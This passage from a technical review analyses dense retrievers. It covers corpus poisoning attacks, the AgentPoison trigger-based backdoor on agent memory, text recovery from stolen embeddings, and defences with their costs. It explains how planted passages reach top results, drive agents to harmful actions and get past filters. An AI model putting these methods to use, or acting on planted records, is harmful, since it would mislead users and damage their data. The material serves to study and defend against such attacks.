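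Suppose the right passage for one question has a cosine similarity of 0.90 and the wrong ones all have 0.75, while for another question the scores are 0.60 and 0.45. If both questions have the same number of wrong passages, the loss is the same. A cut-off of 0.70 would accept every wrong passage for the first question and reject the right one for the second. DPR, ANCE and BGE are also never trained on questions without a right passage. REALM's empty passage works somewhat like a "none of these" option, but only in pretraining.

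In *The Magnitude Mirage*, Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) tested how well the highest score predicts whether a search has found anything relevant, using 11 retrievers and 28 datasets. They measured AUROC, the probability that a successful search has a higher top score than a failed one, which is 0.5 by chance. BGE reached 0.749 on four BEIR datasets. On BRIGHT, whose questions require reasoning, every retriever had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.61, so the top score was almost useless for predicting whether a search had succeeded.

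The difference between the first and twenty-fifth scores worked better, raising AUROC on BEIR from 0.583 to 0.724 for one encoder, Instructor-Large. This may be partly because adding the same number to all of a question's scores doesn't change the difference between any two of them. Holdcroft and colleagues instead emphasise that a relevant passage tends to score noticeably higher than the rest, while a failed search returns many passages with similar scores. They did not train retrievers with other losses, so only the algebra supports the link to the softmax.

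On BRIGHT questions, a language model was right 63.5% of the time when it answered every question and 74.1% of the time when it answered only the 10% with the largest score difference. Choosing the 10% by highest score instead gave 65.8%. The method needs no extra training or model calls, but a gain of about 11 points is small for leaving nine in ten questions unanswered. The score difference could also be misleading when a collection holds 25 equally good passages. Because these datasets contain relevant documents for their questions, the experiment tests failed searches rather than questions that the collection cannot answer.

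The cut-off for declining a question has to suit the collection. *Towards Trustworthy Reranking* (2024) uses a set of example questions to set this cut-off for rerankers, and compares the ranking quality predicted from that set with the quality on new questions. When the system declined 90% of the questions, predictions based on the spread of scores were off by twice as much as those from a linear model fitted to the scores. Developers who can label some typical questions, ideally including a few with no answer in the collection, can therefore set a better cut-off than one copied from another system.

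## Poisoned documents and leaked embeddings

The misleading passages discussed so far reached the top of the results by accident. An attacker can also write passages designed to be retrieved, which is called corpus poisoning. The attacker only needs to add text to the collection, for example by editing Wikipedia or posting on a forum that the system searches, and does not have to change the retriever or the language model. An attacker who copies the stored vectors can also often reconstruct much of the original text.

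### Why closeness is not evidence of truth

A dense retriever's score depends only on the question and passage vectors, so a passage's author, date and website affect the score only if its text mentions them. All five losses reward signs of relevance, whether or not the passage is true.

If most passages on a subject are correct, a relevant passage will usually be correct too, but an attacker can make a passage false while keeping it relevant. Changing "seven" to "nine" in the passage on Alabama's congressional districts leaves its topic and almost all its words the same, so its vector should barely change. In the earlier test with reversed claims, embedding models only slightly preferred the original documents, even though nobody had tried to make the altered ones rank higher.

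### Planted passages in large collections

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, assumed an attacker who has a copy of the retriever and a sample of typical questions, but not the test questions. They added passages to one version of Natural Questions (2.7 million passages) and to MS MARCO (8.8 million). The table gives the share of test questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20.

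| Retriever | Natural Questions, 1 planted | 10 planted | 50 planted | MS MARCO, 50 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% | 34.9% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 13.9% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% | 16.3% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% | 11.6% |

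With 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the Natural Questions collection, the attack succeeded on at least half the questions for every retriever.

All five models were trained with a contrastive loss, so the loss alone can't explain why the attack's success rate ranges from 18.8% to 99.4%. The two Contriever rows are the closest to a controlled comparison, because the second model started as the first and was then trained further on labelled passages. That training cut the attack's success rate by 64 percentage points on MS MARCO, the dataset it used, but by only 18 points on Natural Questions.

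ANCE was more vulnerable than DPR to planted passages on Natural Questions and only slightly less vulnerable on MS MARCO, even though its mined negatives push down passages that rank highly for many questions. This may be because ANCE mines its negatives from the existing collection, while most of the planted passages were strings of unrelated words unlike anything in it.

Such gibberish can displace good passages but won't persuade anyone. When Zhong and colleagues required each planted passage to begin with a conspiracy claim, the attack's success rate against Contriever on Natural Questions fell to 11.7% with one passage and 59.6% with ten.

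Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, developed a stronger attack and tested it on nine retrievers, including ANCE, with MS MARCO's passages. Their attacker also has the retriever's weights, and every planted passage begins with a message of the attacker's choice. The results depended heavily on what the attacker knew about the questions:

| What the attacker knows | Passages planted | Result on the nine retrievers |
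|---|---|---|
| The exact question | 1 | Ranked first every time, on all nine |
| The topic, such as Harry Potter | 10 | In the top ten for over half of new questions, on six |
| Only a broad sample of questions | 100 | In the top ten for 5% to 20% of new questions, on most |

For a known question, the attacker's messages never reached the top ten by themselves. However, these messages were toxic statements unrelated to the question. A false answer would already be on topic, so it might rank well without special preparation.

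Ben-Tov and Sharif then tested planted passages in a complete system. They loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI, a chat application, and added ten passages that disparaged the main character. They prepared the passages using MS MARCO questions, not questions about the books. For 65% of 20 new questions, at least one planted passage was among the three given to the language model, and 35% of the answers turned negative. With the same message but no optimised text, the figures were 5% and 0%.

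In a second test, they invented a phone brand and planted ten advertisements for it among more than 8 million passages. The brand appeared in the top ten results for 76.2% of new questions about buying a phone. The iPhone appeared for 75.0%, although about 115,000 passages mentioned it or related terms. Ten ordinary copies of the advertisement never reached the top ten.

### Why some retrievers are easier to mislead

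A planted passage works best if it scores highly for many questions at once. Its average score over n questions is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\cdot p=\bar q\cdot p,\qquad \bar q=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i$$

so it depends only on the average question vector. If all the vectors have length 1, the highest possible average is the length of that average vector. Its square is the average of all the dot products between questions, which for many questions is close to their average cosine c. The limit is therefore about √c. With c = 0.75, one passage could average a cosine of up to 0.87 with all the questions. With c = 0.1, it could average no more than 0.32.

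This helps explain two of Ben-Tov and Sharif's findings. Attacks on questions about a single topic, which have similar vectors, were much easier than attacks on questions of all kinds. Anisotropy also raises c, and among the retrievers that use cosine, the more anisotropic ones tended to be easier to attack. E5, for example, gives high similarities even to random pairs of texts, and was consistently more vulnerable than MiniLM, whose vectors are more evenly spread. But c can't be the whole explanation, because genuine passages also score higher when vectors are crowded together.

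The limit of √c does not apply to dot products, because the passage vector can be longer than 1. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that dot-product retrievers were more vulnerable, and that their attacks succeeded most on models where the planted passages had unusually long vectors. Optimising a passage for a known question raised its average score from 0.46 to 3.45 against Contriever, but only from 698 to 719 against ANCE. Although ANCE also uses the dot product, an attacker apparently gains little there by lengthening a vector.

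These are correlations between finished models. Ben-Tov and Sharif didn't retrain a retriever with a different similarity measure or more evenly spread vectors, and they leave the question of cause to later work. They also didn't test BGE. The first BGE models have crowded vectors, as E5 does, so if the pattern holds, they would probably be among the easier cosine models to attack. Newer encoders are not clearly safer. The smallest Qwen3 embedding model was about as vulnerable as the average retriever in the study, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Stella was only slightly more resistant.

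### Contrastive and end-to-end retrievers under attack

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two families of retrievers in an attack on the memories of AI agents. The attacker plants a few records in an agent's memory. When the agent's instruction contains a particular phrase, the trigger, the agent is meant to retrieve those records and copy the harmful action they describe. Without the trigger, it is meant to work normally, which makes the attack hard to notice.

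The tests covered an agent that plans a car's movements, one that answers general-knowledge questions and one that manages health records. The table gives the share of test cases in which every record the agent retrieved was planted.

| Task | Records in memory | Planted | Contrastive, GPT-3.5 | End-to-end, GPT-3.5 | Contrastive, Llama 3 | End-to-end, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 | 20 | 80.0% | 84.4% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
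| Questions | 10,000 | 4 | 65.5% | 64.7% | 58.4% | 66.7% |
| Health records | About 700 | 2 | 98.9% | 97.9% | 100.0% | 96.7% |

Neither kind of training protected the agents, and neither was consistently better. The two GPT-3.5 runs on the driving test differed by 4.4 points, which could easily be chance, since the test had 250 cases and the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points if the runs are treated as independent. Chen and colleagues state that they planted fewer than 0.1% of the records, but two planted records out of about 700 is nearly 0.3%.

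Retrieving a planted record doesn't always cause harm. When the agents used GPT-3.5, the car strayed too far from a safe path in 56.8% of cases with the contrastive retriever and 59.6% with the end-to-end one. On the question task, the agent gave a wrong or unhelpful answer in 58.6% and 70.7% of cases, respectively. The attack did not cause all of these failures, because the agent failed on 33% and 40% of the questions before the attack.

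The table also compares fewer retrievers than the family names suggest. For driving, Chen and colleagues trained one retriever with each kind of loss on the same driving data. This is the best available test of the loss itself, and it showed little difference between the losses. On the other two tasks, DPR is the only contrastive retriever and REALM the only end-to-end one. ORQA, ANCE and BGE are not in the comparison.

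### Whether the loss explains which attacks carry over

In a second experiment, which included all five retrievers, Chen and colleagues optimised a trigger for one encoder and used it against the others. The triggers generally worked against the other encoders too, and worked better against those of the same family. Chen and colleagues point to similar training data as the explanation. Another possibility is that retrievers trained with the same kind of loss share the same weaknesses.

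Shared ancestry is another explanation. Ecosyste.ms' *AgentPoison* (2024), a copy of the project's documentation, lists the models to download. The model listed as ORQA is a version of REALM fine-tuned on Natural Questions, according to Hugging Face's *realm-orqa-nq-openqa*. The end-to-end family therefore consists of REALM at two stages of training. Both stages draw on Wikipedia. REALM searched Wikipedia during pretraining on news, according to Hugging Face's *realm-cc-news-pretrained-encoder*, which describes a companion to the listed REALM model.

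The ANCE model comes from the original project, according to Hugging Face's *ance-dpr-question-multi*, and its name suggests that it is a version for question answering. Xiong and colleagues started training those versions from DPR's released weights, so this model probably started from them too.

| Name in the study | Model listed | Ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| REALM | REALM pretrained on news | REALM |
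| ORQA | REALM fine-tuned on Natural Questions | REALM |
| DPR | DPR's question encoder, trained on Natural Questions | DPR |
| ANCE | ANCE's question encoder, apparently for several datasets | Probably DPR |
| BGE | The large English model | Separate |

The five retrievers thus amount to about three separately developed models. A trigger that carries over from ORQA to REALM, or from DPR to ANCE, may do so because the weights are similar. Only comparisons with BGE can help distinguish the effect of the loss from that of inherited weights. If the loss were responsible, triggers should carry over more easily between BGE and DPR than between BGE and REALM, but similar training data could also explain that result.

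The agents also used the encoders differently from how their developers trained them. They encoded the current instruction and the stored instructions with the same encoder and compared them by cosine similarity. DPR's loss compares questions only with passages, so it never directly trains the similarity between two questions, on which this attack depends. The documentation lists DPR's question encoder but names its passage encoder in a sample command, so it is unclear which one the experiments used, though neither was trained for this comparison. Of the five retrievers, only BGE was trained with one encoder and cosine similarity.

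Zhong and colleagues found that passages written to attack Contriever worked on its own fine-tuned version less than 0.5% of the time, and never on a retriever from another model family. AgentPoison's attack probably transfers better because it puts the same trigger in the instruction and in the planted records, and most encoders give similar vectors to texts that share a phrase.

Results for BadChain, one of the older attacks in the *AgentPoison* comparison, support this explanation. A language model writes BadChain's trigger without tailoring it to the retriever. With the contrastive retriever and GPT-3.5, planted records still filled all the places in 43.2% of driving cases and 49.4% of question cases, but in only 11.2% of health-record cases.

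### Recovering text from stolen vectors

To poison a corpus, an attacker needs a text whose vector lies close to a chosen point. Someone who has stolen an embedding has a similar problem, but wants the specific text that produced it. Early attempts recovered only an unordered collection of words, according to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025).

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker can recover whole sentences from stolen vectors. The attacker can run the same encoder on other texts but can't see its weights. A trained language model guesses the text, the encoder turns the guess into a vector, and the model revises the guess based on how far that vector is from the stolen one. The method recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia texts exactly from the vectors of GTR, an encoder built on the language model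 T5. This took up to 50 rounds, keeping several candidates in each, and a single guess without revision recovered none.

Longer texts are harder to recover exactly: with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, exact recovery fell from 60.9% for texts of about 32 tokens to 8.0% for texts averaging 81 tokens. Most of the words in the longer texts were still right, with an F1 score of 84 out of 100 for overlap with the original. The 100-word passages that DPR stores are longer still, so an attacker would probably recover the gist and many of the words, but not an exact copy.

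Even a partial reconstruction of a text from its embedding can expose private information. Morris and colleagues tested the first 32 tokens of hospital notes in which fake names had replaced the real ones. They recovered 89% of the full names, although they reconstructed only 26% of the excerpts exactly.

This is less surprising given that a vector of 768 numbers takes up 3,072 bytes, while 32 tokens of English take up roughly 130. An ORQA vector takes up only 512 bytes and may represent a passage of 288 word pieces, so it probably keeps less detail. BGE's RetroMAE stage trains the encoder to produce vectors that help rebuild the text. That could make its texts easier to recover, though later stages change the vectors. Morris and colleagues did not test any of the five retrievers.

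Later methods reduce what the attacker needs. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, recover the main meaning of a text with fewer encoder queries and without training a separate model for each encoder. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) translates vectors from one encoder's space into another's without any matched pairs. It maps both spaces into a shared one and trains the translation so that a vector translated into the other space and back returns to where it started. If the translation is accurate enough, an attacker could move stolen vectors into the space of a familiar encoder and recover the text there. Hiding which encoder produced them would then offer little protection. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) uses code from the 2023 study to attack commercial embedding models.

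Adding random noise to the stored vectors is an easy defence. Morris and colleagues report a noise level that lowered retrieval quality by only 2% and cut reconstruction quality, measured by matching word sequences, to 13% of its original value. But they also report that noise ten times as strong left retrieval intact and reduced reconstruction by only 10%. These results can't both be right, so at least one figure is probably a misprint. They also describe noise as a defence against naive attacks, and an attacker could train on noisy vectors. Their main advice, to protect embeddings as carefully as the texts themselves, is safer.

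### What the defences achieve and cost

A filter can detect some planted passages by their unnatural text. Zhong and colleagues separated theirs from Wikipedia's almost perfectly using the probabilities that GPT-2, a small language model, assigned to the words. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that such a filter also stopped their standard attack on E5 without removing any genuine passage. But when they made the planted text more fluent, the attack kept most of its success. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) also describes planted passages that this kind of filter has trouble detecting, even though they make no sense to a reader. A false passage written in ordinary English would be even harder to detect.

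For dot-product retrievers, limiting the length of passage vectors works better. The correct formula for a limit of α is

$$E_{\text{clip}}(p)=E(p)\,\frac{\min(\lVert E(p)\rVert,\alpha)}{\lVert E(p)\rVert}$$

Zhong and colleagues print the fraction upside down, which would make long vectors longer. With α = 1.75, the attack's success rate against Contriever fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, and top-20 retrieval accuracy without an attack fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. Their attacker didn't adapt to the limit. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested an attack that keeps vectors short, against a filter that removes unusually long ones. The attack still got a document into the top ten for 9.6% of new questions on a topic. Length limits give no extra protection to a retriever such as BGE, because all its vectors already have the same length.

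Rephrasing the user's instruction before the search can disrupt a trigger. On the health-record task in *AgentPoison*, it lowered retrieval of planted records from 98.9% to 34.0% and harmful deletions from 58.3% to 17.0%, with no loss of accuracy. The paper's main table shows only the other two tasks, where rephrasing helped little. On the question task, retrieval of planted records rose from 65.5% to 94.4%, and accuracy without the trigger fell from 65.7% to 60.1%. A defence should not increase retrieval of planted records this much, so other settings may have changed between the runs. Rephrasing also requires an extra model call for each instruction.

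BM25 may help as part of a hybrid search. Zhong and colleagues' attack had a 0% success rate against BM25, both with passages written to fool Contriever and with passages aimed at BM25 itself. Under reciprocal rank fusion, a planted passage that ranks first in the dense list but is missing from BM25's list scores 1/61, or 0.0164. A genuine passage that ranks sixtieth in both lists scores 0.0167, so it would rank above the planted one. This protection is weaker if the attacker knows the question and can include its words in the planted passage.

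Another defence has the language model answer from each retrieved passage separately and combines the answers. With ten passages and a simple majority vote, an attacker would need six planted passages among the ten to be sure of winning. Chen and colleagues argue that their attack would defeat such a defence because its passages often fill every place, but they did not test this. The defence needs a model call for each passage, and it can miss answers that depend on two passages together.

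Developers can also train the retriever on examples of planted passages. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* reports that this made attacks less successful without harming retrieval, but describes the results as preliminary.

Every poisoning attack described here depends on planting text, so controlling who can add text addresses the cause. The system then either loses useful public sources or needs someone to review new material. Spot checks afterwards are a poor substitute. If an attacker plants ten passages among MS MARCO's 8.8 million, a random check of 100,000 passages has only about an 11% chance of including any of them. An agent's memory needs the same control over new records, because two planted records were enough for the attack to work in the health-record test.
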